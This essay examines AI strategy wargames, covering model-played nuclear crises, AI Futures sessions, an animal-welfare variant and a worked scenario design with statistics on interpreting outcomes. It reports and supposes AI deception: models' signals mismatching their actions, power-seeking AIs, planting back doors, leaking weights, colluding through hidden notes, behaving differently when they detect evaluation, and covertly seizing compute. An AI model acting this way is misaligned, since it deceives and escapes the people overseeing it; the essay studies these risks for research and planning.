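No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so the game can't show whether people would have done better. The experts also knew they were judging an AI, which may have made them look for machine-like faults. A fairer test would give them anonymous records of games, half with a human playing Russia and half with a model, and ask them which was which. An expert who was guessing would get at least 15 of 20 right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would be hard to attribute to luck.

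### Experts and models in the same crisis

Models that play like people could stand in for human players in wargames. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that the best players are often overbooked, and that analysts could train models on data about particular roles instead. A small group could then play against a simulated Chinese leadership whenever it liked. The Arctic game doesn't test this proposal, because its model had no special training in Russian decision-making.

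*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison, between the decisions of national security experts and those of language models in a US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

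That is a good reason not to have used those models as substitutes for experts, but it is weaker evidence about today's models. Lamparth and colleagues published their code and data, except for information that would compromise the human players' privacy. Researchers could therefore give newer models the same crisis and compare them with the same experts without recruiting anyone.

Comparisons between models and people should cover the spread of answers as well as the average. Suppose experts rate how forcefully they would respond from 0 to 10, and half choose 2 while the other half choose 8. A model that always chooses 5 matches their average but acts like none of them. In a game with one President, using this model for the role would leave out the cases in which an unusually cautious or reckless leader changes the outcome.

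Playing well is also different from playing like a person. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) tests strategic reasoning with 1,208 questions and also reports how often a model-based agent wins a military game. Averaged over 16 scenarios, the agent won 19% of games against one demonstration opponent and 63% against another. Teaching it tactics that no human commander would use could raise both figures, but would make it play less like a person.

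### Is it still a wargame if nobody plays?

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to run wargames with only language models, because wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, not to find the best moves. Much of their value lies in the players' reasons for their decisions, which they explain in the debrief. A game between models can provide data about language models, but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to write scenarios, advise human players and sort through the notes afterwards. The AI assistants in the CIA's Snow Globe game fit this approach.

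Their objection is convincing for games about human decisions. If language models had filled every seat in RAND's Robot Insurgency, the lists of what officials want to know would be much less useful. But in an AI Futures session, at least one seat belongs to an AI, and a person who plays it is imitating something else, just as a model does when it plays the President. A model that plays the AI is at least related to what the organiser wants to study. It therefore makes sense to judge each seat separately, which favours games in which people play the governments and models play the AIs.

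League and Dawson want to define wargames more broadly, as a way to study decision-makers of any kind. They expect teams of people and AIs to make a growing number of strategic decisions, and a game without the AI would leave out part of the team. This argument doesn't depend on the AI having a mind, because an adviser's habits affect the decision either way.

### Acting out a story

Games about AI behaviour have a different problem, because a model playing a power-seeking AI may just repeat takeover stories from its training data. In a set of League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. The model seemed to be following the historical record instead of responding to the situation.

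An AI player might recite a takeover in the same way. The organiser can test for this by changing the game world so the usual plot no longer works. For example, the briefing could say that no computer outside the company is powerful enough to run the AI. If the model still has its character escape to the internet, it is probably following a story.

It also helps not to assign the role of villain. Suppose an organiser thinks there is a 20% chance that a model really tends to seek power. Told to play a power-hungry AI, a model with this tendency might seize power in 90% of games, and a model without it in 80%, because both know the part. These numbers and the ones below are invented. After one seizure of power, the organiser's estimate should be

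0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

which is hardly higher than before. Now suppose the model's role is just to manage a company's data centres, and nobody mentions power, although having more of it would help. If a model with the tendency seizes power in 40% of these games and a model without it in 5%, the estimate after one seizure becomes

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

The game with the ordinary role will usually be less dramatic, but a seizure of power in it is much better evidence.

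Recitation can still be dangerous. League and Dawson count it as part of how a model behaves, and want to find out when a model stops reasoning and starts reciting. A deployed AI that learns of a plan to replace it might act out a familiar story about an AI that resists, and the harm would be the same whether or not the AI "meant" it. So an organiser who finds evidence of recitation should ask which real situations resemble the story.

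### Lies and alliances

Payne's players could lie, since their public signals didn't have to match their actions. Claude's and GPT-5.2's signals matched their actions 72–75% of the time, and Gemini's only 50%. Claude was honest in 84% of its low-level actions, but it went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

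The design makes this reading less certain. According to the detailed rules, a rival sees each signal only on the next turn, along with the action, though another passage describes signals as messages within the turn. If the detailed rules are right, a false signal can affect a player's reputation but can't hide the move it accompanies. Payne's most dramatic example is GPT-5.2's attack on the final turn of a game, after many turns of restraint. The attack surprised its rival, but GPT-5.2's signal for that turn was honest. It signalled a nuclear campaign at level 725 and, by Payne's account, chose exactly that level before an accident raised it to 1,000.

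Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that copies of an AI will form one faction when they have opposing roles. In games that models played against themselves, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. However, each model played itself only once, and the copies had no common enemy or shared interest, such as protecting their weights from deletion.

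Payne's games have only two sides, so they can't show how coalitions form. Other researchers have studied collusion between model agents in auctions, and deception and trust in a game about traitors. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) includes both experiments in its review of 100 studies of AI in wargames. In both, fixed rules determine what happens after the agents talk. This makes results easier to measure, but it leaves out much of what makes a secret deal between AI factions hard to keep, such as a leak or a government that changes its mind.

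An organiser could study coalitions in a game with three AI factions, two played by copies of one model and one by a different model. Any two factions can win together, and the organiser shuffles the roles between games. If the choice of partner had nothing to do with weights, the two copies would form the winning pair in about a third of games, or 20 out of 60. Chance would be unlikely to explain 28 or more. The organiser could also tell half of the players which factions run on the same weights, to show whether the copies cooperate because they recognise each other or because they think alike. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that real agents can organise without permission, but only a controlled game can vary which agents share weights.

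### Open-ended games and real conduct

Most of the published experiments also differ from an AI Futures session in how open-ended they are. Matlin and colleagues call a game fully open-ended only if players can propose any move and the adjudicator can invent the result. They sorted the 100 studies by these two features.

| | Fixed rules decide the result | The adjudicator can invent the result |
|---|---|---|
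| **Players choose from set moves** | 52 | 6 |
| **Players can propose anything** | 34 | 8 |

Only eight studies, including the one on Snow Globe, are open-ended in both respects. Payne's game came out after the review. Its players write free-form statements, but its menu and territory formula would put it close to the 52. Findings from such games may not carry over to open-ended ones. A model that never chooses a concession from a menu might still propose a ceasefire that the menu didn't offer.

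Matlin and colleagues warn that in open-ended play a model may introduce bias or needless escalation, and that the risk grows when models are both players and adjudicators. An agreeable model playing an enemy may also go along with a bad plan instead of exploiting the plan's weaknesses.

They advise including human experts or simple rule-following programs for comparison, rewording the same scenario several times, and running it with several models. If rewording the scenario changes the outcome from a treaty to a war, the organiser has learned more about the effect of the wording than about AI. Models should also give a confidence level for each decision, so that people know which ones to check.

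None of this shows that a model will behave the same way outside the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) scripted nine rounds of a worsening conflict between two fictional nations, then had nine models choose the final move in different languages. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, had refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered once the researchers presented the same decision as a move in a board game. The rules also made launching the best move every time. A launch in that game is therefore poor evidence that the model would advise a real President to launch.

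Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better or worse than usual. Matlin and colleagues recommend asking the model whether it thinks it is being evaluated, checking its reasoning for signs that it does, and repeating the affected runs. These steps are difficult in a scenario game because the model usually recognises that the crisis is fictional. An organiser can at least compare games that are openly described as AI safety tests with games that present the same choices as routine company work.

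A better check is whether a game can reproduce a past event. An organiser could turn the situation before the Hugging Face attack into a scenario, without revealing what came next, and use a model whose training data ended before the attack. In the real attack, more than half of the agents in contact with one another joined in. If hardly any of the agents in the game did, the organiser would have good reason to distrust the game's more peaceful predictions.

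## How much can the outcome of a game tell us?

Even if every player acted realistically, a game would show only one of the many ways events could go. People have long disagreed about how much that is worth. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts inside RAND in 1964 about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant.

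Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended the games. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* quotes his remark that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can suggest some of them, even in a single game. After "Optimal China", for example, safety test designers can ask whether their tests would catch an AI that gains power only by giving ordinary advice. That question is useful even if the rest of the game was implausible.

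A game can also expose a hidden assumption. In Robot Insurgency, one group noticed that its plans relied on networks the AI had probably compromised. A game can show that a path is coherent, too, because people with opposing interests took each step and those who wanted to block it couldn't. If the facilitator's rulings were fair, that is a good answer to the claim that the path is impossible.

But a single game can't show how likely the path is. If an ending has happened once, we can't tell from that whether it would occur in 5% of games or 60%. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, similarly says that wargames can explain how and why an outcome came about but don't predict what will happen in a crisis.

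### Counting games

Humans won easily in one of the two attempts at a pause, the game that resembled "Plan A", and the AIs won easily in the other, "Optimal China". Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare small samples like this. Its p-value is how often randomly reassigning the scenario labels, with the endings unchanged, would produce a split at least as extreme as the one observed. With one human win and one AI win, there are only two ways to assign the labels, and both give perfectly opposite endings. So p = 1, which is no evidence of a difference between the scenarios.

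With *n* games of each scenario and perfectly opposite endings, the formula is

p = 2 / (number of ways to choose *n* games out of 2*n*)

There are 20 ways to choose three games out of six, so with three games in each group, p = 2/20 = 0.1. With four games in each group, p = 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Games of each scenario | p if the endings are perfectly opposite | p if one game breaks the pattern |
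|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

Most real differences won't be this clear. Suppose humans would win 70% of games in one scenario and 40% in the other. An organiser would need to run more than 40 games of each scenario to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. The AI Futures Project reports a little over 30 runs of its exercise in total.

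Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the test assumes that the games are independent. If one facilitator runs all four games of the first scenario and another runs all four of the second, the different endings could come from the facilitators, and with only two facilitators to compare, p is back to 1. The same is true if one group of friends plays every game of one scenario. Using one facilitator for all eight games doesn't solve the problem. If that person expects an American-led pause to work, that belief can influence four rulings in a row, and the organiser will count one opinion as four results.

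Another difficulty is that the opening texts of two scenarios usually differ in several ways, such as who wants the pause, how much time is left and what the AI wants. An organiser could play both a hundred times and be sure that the endings differ, but still not know which difference in the texts mattered. The remedy is to change one thing, run the game again, and assign players and facilitators to the versions at random. RAND built a game partly for this purpose at the end of the Cold War. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes the design, which let researchers change important variables, rerun the game and record the play for later analysis.

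### What pushes the results in one direction

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove a bias that all the games share. The choice of players is an obvious source of such bias. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists created political-military simulations called the Cold War Games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists showed restraint. Someone who watched only one group would have formed a very different idea of nuclear war from someone who watched only the other. Intelligence Rising's 43 games have this problem too, since nearly all of them included people who worked in AI or were training to do so.

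The facilitator's beliefs matter most when the game has few rules, and experience may not correct them. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of a paper by George Wright, describes a review of 20 studies of expert judgement. Experts did well in only six, in areas such as weather forecasting and bridge. The reviewers concluded that good judgement depends on whether the task lies within the expert's professional experience and whether people can learn to do it well. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts the next day, but even a facilitator who has ruled on many AI takeovers has never found out whether any of the rulings was correct.

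A late starting date leaves no time for slow measures, so players may conclude that only emergency ones matter. Their result also applies only if the world reaches that starting point. If the opening situation has a 20% chance of occurring, and the AI would win 60% of the time from there, this path adds 12 percentage points to the overall risk, but the games provide no information about the other 80% of futures.

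The capability schedule can have a similar effect. If superintelligence arrives before players could finish a treaty, an organiser's finding that treaties fail mostly reflects the schedule.

**Limited imagination** leaves some moves out of a game. A reader of AI 2027 asked one of its authors why, in the slowdown ending, Agent-4 doesn't prepare for getting caught. It could plant a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leak damaging information about the staff who want to restrain it. The author called this the best objection the group had received so far and said that none of these moves had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

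If there had been 25 games, each an independent chance for such a move to appear, its absence would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The games don't establish even that limit, because human players aren't a random sample of the plans a superintelligence would consider. The author did think the back door and the theft were riskier for the AI than political influence. But in the AI Futures Project's later story about rival AIs, Agent-4 secretly helps a Chinese theft.

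Players may also prefer drama, because a quiet pause is dull and they don't have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war. Researchers noticed this possibility early. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared the escalation of violence in games with that in real crises. The bias can also go the other way, since Adler's group hoped for a peaceful ending, so a reader can't correct for it by assuming that every game is a bit too violent.

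Finally, **selective reporting** can distort the apparent win rate. Suppose the AI wins 10 of 30 games. Players write about half of the AI's victories but only a tenth of the other games, which seem less interesting. The public then sees five accounts in which the AI won and two in which it didn't, so the AI appears to win 71% of the time instead of 33%.

Publishing every game would remove this problem. In a Hoover Institution interview, the wargaming scholar Jacquelyn Schneider says she had to publish her game's full design and data so that others could replicate it. The US Department of Defense generally doesn't do this. In the archives, she found that detailed records of players' moves usually exist only where a stenographer sat with the people running the game. The organiser of an AI game could do better with very little effort by announcing each session beforehand and publishing its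 ending afterwards, even if it was boring.

### A test for policies

Many defenders of these games would accept most of this, because they don't use the games to estimate probabilities. One of their arguments is that a policy should at least work in a concrete story. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) argue in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many proposals prove flawed when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they help. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an action that would serve their interests.

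Their example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. In AI 2027, OpenBrain doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain risks losing control if it continues and losing its lead if it stops. A liability law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it doesn't get the company out of this situation.

Turner and Kokotajlo also found a flaw in their plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human, but then realised that much of the technology to verify such an agreement didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

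They don't think passing this test makes a policy good. They compare it to the blueprint a building firm has to submit with a bid, which doesn't earn the firm the contract but makes bad bids easier to reject.

This is a sensible standard for a grand plan, and a game can apply it more strictly than a written story can, because a person playing China has no reason to behave as the plan requires. However, a policy may fail the test more because of the story than because of its own flaws. Liability might work well in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI, and Turner and Kokotajlo accept that it could be a useful part of a larger package.

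### Does acting out a conflict help to predict it?

Defenders also argue that players leave with a better model of events because they had to respond to real opponents instead of imagining them. Research on forecasting gives this some support. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played their rivals before a new market opened. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about the market. One of the managers later said that the role-play "had already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it.

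The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested the method on real conflicts, with the names disguised. Each role-player, usually a student, received a description of one character and then of the conflict. The group negotiated, typically for up to an hour, and matched its decision to one on a list. Other students and experts in game theory just read the material and predicted the decision.

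One of these conflicts was a dispute between Iraq and Syria in 1975. Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which left Iraq short of water, and both armies were massing at the border. The participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. Syria released water, and nine of the ten role-playing groups got this right.

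*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results from eight conflicts. Role-players were right 62% of the time, while game theorists and students using their own judgement were each right 31% of the time. Random choice would have scored 28%. The most common answer among the role-playing groups was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was a protest by Dutch artists, where only 29% of the groups got the right answer.

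The benefit seems to come from the interaction. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked people to imagine themselves in each side's position without acting out the roles. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, hardly better than chance, while groups that acted out the roles reached 60%. This is a good reason to prefer a game to a scenario in which one author imagines every side.

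Critics of the first study suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. Green responded by adding three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict before. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39%, but role-players reached 63%. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong argued that the flaws in Green's original design favoured game theory, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger.

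Another critic, Bolton, objected that designers need some game theory even to set up a role-play. A designer must at least know who the parties are and what they want. That is fairly easy for Iraq and Syria, but people often disagree about it for an AI game.

Other weaknesses in the research seem more serious. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict had ended, when they could already know the actual decision. Role-play also faced weak competition. Green found in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* that even experts do little better than guessing when they rely on unaided judgement. Beating them doesn't show that role-play would beat practised forecasters who study similar past cases and pool their estimates.

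In 2005, Green knew of no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence (2012) later ran an independent test, reported in *Wisdom of group forecasts*, in which 13 groups of business students forecast sales of 20 products. The average error was 10.4% in groups with roles such as marketing director and 11.7% in groups without roles, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.215). With so few groups, the study could have missed a real benefit. The students were also trying to agree on a number, a kind of task Green makes no claim about.

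Prediction is harder with AI games than with Green's conflicts. His role-players had to get one decision right, whereas a scenario game involves a series of decisions. If each decision independently had a 62% chance of matching reality, five in a row would all match only about 9% of the time. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) also recommends that players somewhat resemble the people they represent, which isn't possible when the role is a superintelligence.

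The research is therefore most relevant to the human decisions within an AI game, such as whether Washington would accept a Chinese offer to pause. Like the water dispute, that is a single choice by people with fairly well-known interests. The research is less relevant to whether an AI could persuade the President to change a model spec, which is not a choice of that kind.

### From a lesson to a forecast that can be scored

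An organiser can find out whether a game taught its players anything by turning its lesson into a forecast. This could be done with the lesson from "Optimal China" that a worried China can't get the United States to agree to a pause.

1. **State the lesson so that it could be wrong.** For example, "If China proposes a limit on AI training, the United States will refuse to negotiate."
2. **Choose an early step that events can settle soon.** Nobody can score a forecast about an AI takeover after the takeover. A suitable question would be: "If China's government publicly proposes a binding limit on the computing power used to train AI during 2027, will the US government open formal negotiations on it within six months?"
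3. **Fix the answers and the deadline before the next game.** The list might be that the United States opens negotiations, publicly refuses without opening them, or does neither. Somebody who didn't design the game should write it, and the organiser should name the official statements that will decide the answer. If China makes no proposal, the question is void, so it helps to add a second one about whether China will make such a proposal at all.
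4. **Have several groups act out that decision.** Use different facilitators and let each group choose from the list. If eight of ten groups refuse to negotiate, that is evidence for a refusal, but it doesn't make the probability 80%, because the groups share a briefing and many of the same biases.
5. **Ask for probabilities before and after.** Players give theirs before the briefing and after the debrief. Similar people, chosen at random from the same pool, spend the same amount of time reading and discussing the material without playing. Otherwise the organiser can't tell whether the game helped or whether people just thought about the question for longer.
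6. **Score everyone when the answer is known.** The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better.

Suppose a player puts the chance of negotiations at 20% before the game and 35% after it.

| | Forecast before: 20% | Forecast after: 35% |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiations open** | 0.64 | 0.42 |
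| **No negotiations** | 0.04 | 0.12 |

If negotiations open, the game will seem to have improved the forecast, and if they don't, it will seem to have made it worse. One question isn't enough to tell which is true. Even if 35% was exactly the right probability, the average gain would be only about 0.02 per question, much less than the variation due to chance. The organiser would need about 160 independent questions with gains of this size to clearly distinguish the improvement from luck. At ten questions per session, that means at least 16 sessions, and more if the questions in a session depend on the same events. A single organiser may never run that many, but several could together if they gave their players the same questions and published all the scores.

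## How do you write, test and share a variant scenario?

Organisers can combine their results only if they ran the same game or know exactly how their versions differed, and few publish enough detail for others to check. The best-documented variant adapts the AI Futures exercise to farm animals. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes this variant and the materials for running it again.

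### The animal welfare wargame

Sentient Futures, an organisation that wants to steer the future towards the welfare of all sentient beings, first ran the AI Futures exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote a new opening about animals and tried it at a conference. After more changes, 19 leaders of the animal movement played the game in Warsaw in September 2025, in four rounds over three hours. They worked in pairs, which makes about ten roles, and the organisers matched the roles to people's expertise. These included governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media.

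The game's scenario began in January 2029, with J. D. Vance's administration governing the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, a system that uses AI to run caged-chicken farms, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, players learned that American companies had developed AGI.

Golden Wing was a success. It supplied Africa with cheap protein, and when the European Union blocked the chicken, China offered a cage-free version. Advocates campaigned against Golden Wing in several African regions but hardly changed what people bought. The United States had banned cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, in the first round. It also refused to import the chicken, so American meat companies built similar systems. Many other countries invested in alternative proteins, largely because they feared for their food supply in a war.

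The advocates' finances changed just as quickly. Employees of AI companies who cared about animals became extremely rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. But the American government, under pressure from meat industry lobbyists, revoked or froze the nonprofit status of some groups, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the President. An early coalition between welfare and rights groups helped the advocates through these losses.

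Vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until the United States had AGI, when the company no longer needed the strikers and the government ordered it to fire them. Meanwhile, welfare groups and meat companies had started defining measures of animal welfare for the automated farms. This work lost momentum because no law or retailer required anyone to use the measures, and the welfare groups went back to opposing the industry.

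China's government also proposed eating more chicken and less pork, since chickens need less feed for the same amount of meat. People resisted because pork matters so much in Chinese culture. This left the players with the awkward question of whether animal advocates should defend pork, since it takes dozens of chickens to replace the meat from one pig. Few people would have thought of that question beforehand, and it is worth discussing even if nothing else in the game was realistic.

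By the last round, a brief agreement to pause AI development had collapsed, China was stockpiling food and a world war seemed close. All three of Sentient Futures' games, including the one with the original rules, ended with escalation between the United States and China. The similar endings are weaker evidence than they might seem, because the animal variant kept the AI race and added chickens, so players who ran governments always had something more urgent to deal with than animals.

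The failure of the animal campaigns is also hard to interpret. One participant said the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that any of them had worked out a strategy beforehand, so the game may greatly understate what the movement could do with a plan. The strike also failed partly because AGI arrived halfway through the game. If AGI had arrived after the fourth round, the same strike might have looked like a great success.

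After the game, the organisers found some of its wilder events less implausible, partly because the American activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated the next day. But a game with this many shocks will usually include one that resembles something in the news.

If Sentient Futures ran the game again, it would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. That would be better for testing campaigns, but it would hide one of the game's more interesting results, that governments in a crisis forgot about animals. A compromise would be to require only companies, funders and advocates to do something about food or animals each round, and leave governments free to choose their actions. The briefing also needs to explain AI more clearly, because several teams tried to use specialised tools for unrelated jobs, such as a protein model to target campaigns.

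### From a question to a second run

The following procedure works for most variants of an AI Futures game.

1. Write the question in one sentence, so that the game could answer it either way. "What will AI do to animals?" is too broad. "Do consumer campaigns still change what people eat when war threatens the food supply?" is better.

2. Change one assumption and keep the original version for comparison. Sentient Futures did run the original first, but its variant changed the date, the topic and the roles together, so nobody can say which change caused a difference. This problem is common. League and Dawson say that most of the wargames they reviewed that call themselves analytic didn't run enough games for comparison.

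3. Set the starting date, and list who owns the world's AI chips and which AI factions run on them. The date needs regular updating. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, in its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that can do the work of a remote employee.

4. Give each role an aim, some means of achieving it and a private fact. In *AGI development role playing game*, a variant of Intelligence Rising for 8 to 20 players, each of the four groups also has secret weaknesses. Written weaknesses save time because players can see for themselves what they can't do, without asking the facilitator.

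5. Write the goal table for the AIs, with the odds of each result, and decide whether copies with the same weights share a roll.

6. Choose how to settle contested actions, then check that there is enough time. Organisers in Munich planned ten-minute turns for up to 20 people, which leaves 30 seconds each if everyone speaks in turn. The Montréal group allows half an hour per turn. Its facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice only when an outcome is really uncertain.

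7. Playtest the first round by itself. This takes half an hour and reveals most of the confusing rules. The full job is much bigger. Sentinel, which made the Telegram game grim, spent about a month of working time on the rules and printouts of its wargames, according to *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*.

8. Fix whatever confused the players, but leave the rules alone if the only problem is that the ending disappointed you. Then give the new version a number.

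9. Run it again with new players and record what happens. Games from before a rule change belong to the old version, so they shouldn't count towards the result.

### A worked example with no dominant AI

The reader who expected thousands or millions of separate AIs disagreed with the organisers of the 2026 AI Futures session about whether the AI copies in one company's data centres act together. A variant scenario can test how much the answer matters.

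The simplest way to write a variant is to keep chip ownership the same and change only how the copies are divided into factions. In the original scenario, all of a company's copies form one AI faction, and the largest faction has 20% of the world's compute. In the variant, each company's copies split into two equal factions, so none starts with more than 10%. This doubles the effective number of factions from about 11 to 22.

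Here is a one-page brief for the facilitator, in which every name and number is invented.

**Ten Percent, version 0.1**

*Question:* If each company's AI copies split into two factions with different tasks, does power stay spread out?

The scenario opens in January 2028, when AI can do the work of a good remote employee. Alder and Birch are American companies, and Cedar is Chinese. Alder owns 20% of the world's AI compute, and the other two own 16% each. The facilitator plays the thousands of small AIs that run on the remaining 48%, none with more than 1%. The game has twelve players and five half-hour rounds, each covering two months.

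| Role | Compute | Aim | Private fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US President | None | Stay ahead of China and keep the White House in November | Can seize one data centre, once |
| China's leader | Controls Cedar's 16% | Prevent American dominance | A spy at Birch can copy its weights |
| Alder's chief executive | Owns 20% | Train the next model first | Alder's money runs out after round 3 |
| Birch's chief executive | Owns 16% | Win the Pentagon's business | Alder has secretly offered to buy Birch |
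| Leader of a group of smaller countries | Hosts 12%, all of it running small AIs | Keep AI affordable for everyone | Can cut the power to these data centres |
| Press and safety groups | None | Find out what the AIs want | Have a source inside Alder |
| Alder-1 | 10% | Build the next model | The next model will need Alder-2's chips |
| Alder-2 | 10% | Serve business customers | Reads the email of Birch's chip supplier |
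| Birch-1 | 8% | Advise American officials | Drafts the President's daily briefing |
| Birch-2 | 8% | Do safety research | Has a test that catches half of misaligned AIs |
| Cedar-1 | 8% | Advise Chinese officials | Knows about the spy at Birch |
| Cedar-2 | 8% | Run factories and ports | Could stop China's exports for a week |

For the goal table, you roll a ten-sided die once for each company. A company's two factions get the same result because they share weights, but each also keeps its own task.

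| Roll | What the company's AIs want besides their tasks |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nothing. They are honest with their owners and accept being shut down |
| 3–7 | To keep running, but they won't break the law to do so |
| 8–10 | To control as much compute as they can without getting caught |

*First-round events:*

- New chips worth 4% of the world's compute go on sale, and anyone with money can bid.
- A cold spell strains the American power grid. The President must choose whether Alder or Birch switches off a quarter of its chips for this round.
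- One of the small AIs secretly offers to carry messages between the AI players. The human players don't hear about this.

Each player writes down one action per round. If somebody could stop the action, the facilitator announces the odds on a six-sided die before the player commits to it. Compute changes hands only when its owner agrees or somebody takes it. AI players communicate only by written notes, which the facilitator keeps.

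The designer expects at least 80% of games to end with no bloc holding more than 30% of the world's compute. A bloc is a set of AI factions that carried out a joint plan in both of the last two rounds. If three or more of the first four games end with a bloc above that share, that counts against the expectation.

The designer has reason to expect this. In the original version, any two of the three company AIs have more than 30% between them, so one agreement is enough. In the variant, four of the six factions have to agree, unless one of them has already grown. But the factions might agree easily, especially if several of them share goals.

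If the designer is right that only 20% of games produce a bloc, there is a less than 3% chance that three or more of the first four will. Two games with a bloc wouldn't be very surprising, since the chance of two or more is 18%. Four games without a bloc wouldn't prove the designer right, because even if half of all games produced one, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the first four did.

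To run the original version with the same roles for twelve people, the organiser gives each company's two AI sheets to a pair of players, who share all their information and agree on a single plan. Each pair still gets two actions. The organiser can also reuse the three goal rolls from a game of the variant, so that any difference between the two games isn't due to different rolls. If blocs are about equally common in both versions, it may not matter much for power whether a company's copies are one faction or two.

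The written notes matter because six people in a corridor can form an alliance much more easily than AIs whose owners are trying to keep them apart. The notes don't solve the problem completely, because each AI player still knows that the other five exist and roughly what they can do. An organiser might later test a version in which the AI players have to find one another first.

### What to put in a scenario pack

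A stranger should be able to run the game from the pack without contacting the designer. Sentient Futures comes close to this. It released the following materials:

- the opening scenario and a cheat sheet for players
- introductory slides with instructions for play
- a preparation packet to email to players
- identity cards and probability cards to print
- notes for tracking time, actions and results during the game
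- application and feedback forms

For a game with an AI player, the pack also needs the goal table, the schedule of AI capabilities and a few examples of how the facilitator ruled on difficult actions. Without the examples, which are easy to forget, a second facilitator may allow actions that the first would have considered impossible.

The designer should keep the facilitator's documents in a separate file. A player who has read the brief for Ten Percent knows about the spy at Birch and can ruin the game without meaning to. According to the Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide*, participants shouldn't see the scenario until the day of the exercise, because real incidents come as a surprise. That makes sense when testing how an office responds to an emergency. But the animal organisations in Warsaw needed more preparation, so the designer of a long strategic game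 should give players their roles and background reading in advance and hold back only the events and other players' secrets.

A pack can also release information one round at a time. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* describes The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak, adjudicated by a language model. The American team got a general introduction with the rules and a briefing on its own goals, then a new team packet and a feed of news headlines for the first turn. The player who came second published these documents along with the exact text of the moves. Readers can therefore compare what the player knew with what the player did, which most accounts of AI Futures sessions don't allow. But anyone who reads the documents before playing will know what is coming.

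### What to put in the log

The log should start with the version number, the date, the facilitator's experience with the game and how many players had played before. It should then give the goal rolls, each faction's compute share after every round, all the actions and the ending. If a language model played or adjudicated, the log should also give the model's exact name and settings, because the same prompts may produce a very different game with a later model.

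An entry for one action in Ten Percent might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Action as written** | Alder-2 secretly lends Birch-1 a tenth of its chips in return for an early look at the President's briefing |
| **Who knows** | Alder-2, Birch-1 and the facilitator |
| **Odds and reason** | Alder notices on a 5 or 6, because it checks how its chips are used only once a month |
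| **Roll and result** | 3, so Alder doesn't notice |
| **Compute afterwards** | Alder-2 has 9% and Birch-1 has 9% |

The reason for the odds is the most useful part of the log for a critic. Someone who works in data centres might say that an owner would notice missing chips within an hour, and another group could then replay the round with better odds for Alder. If the facilitator recorded only that the deal stayed secret, nobody could tell whether they had considered the chance of discovery.

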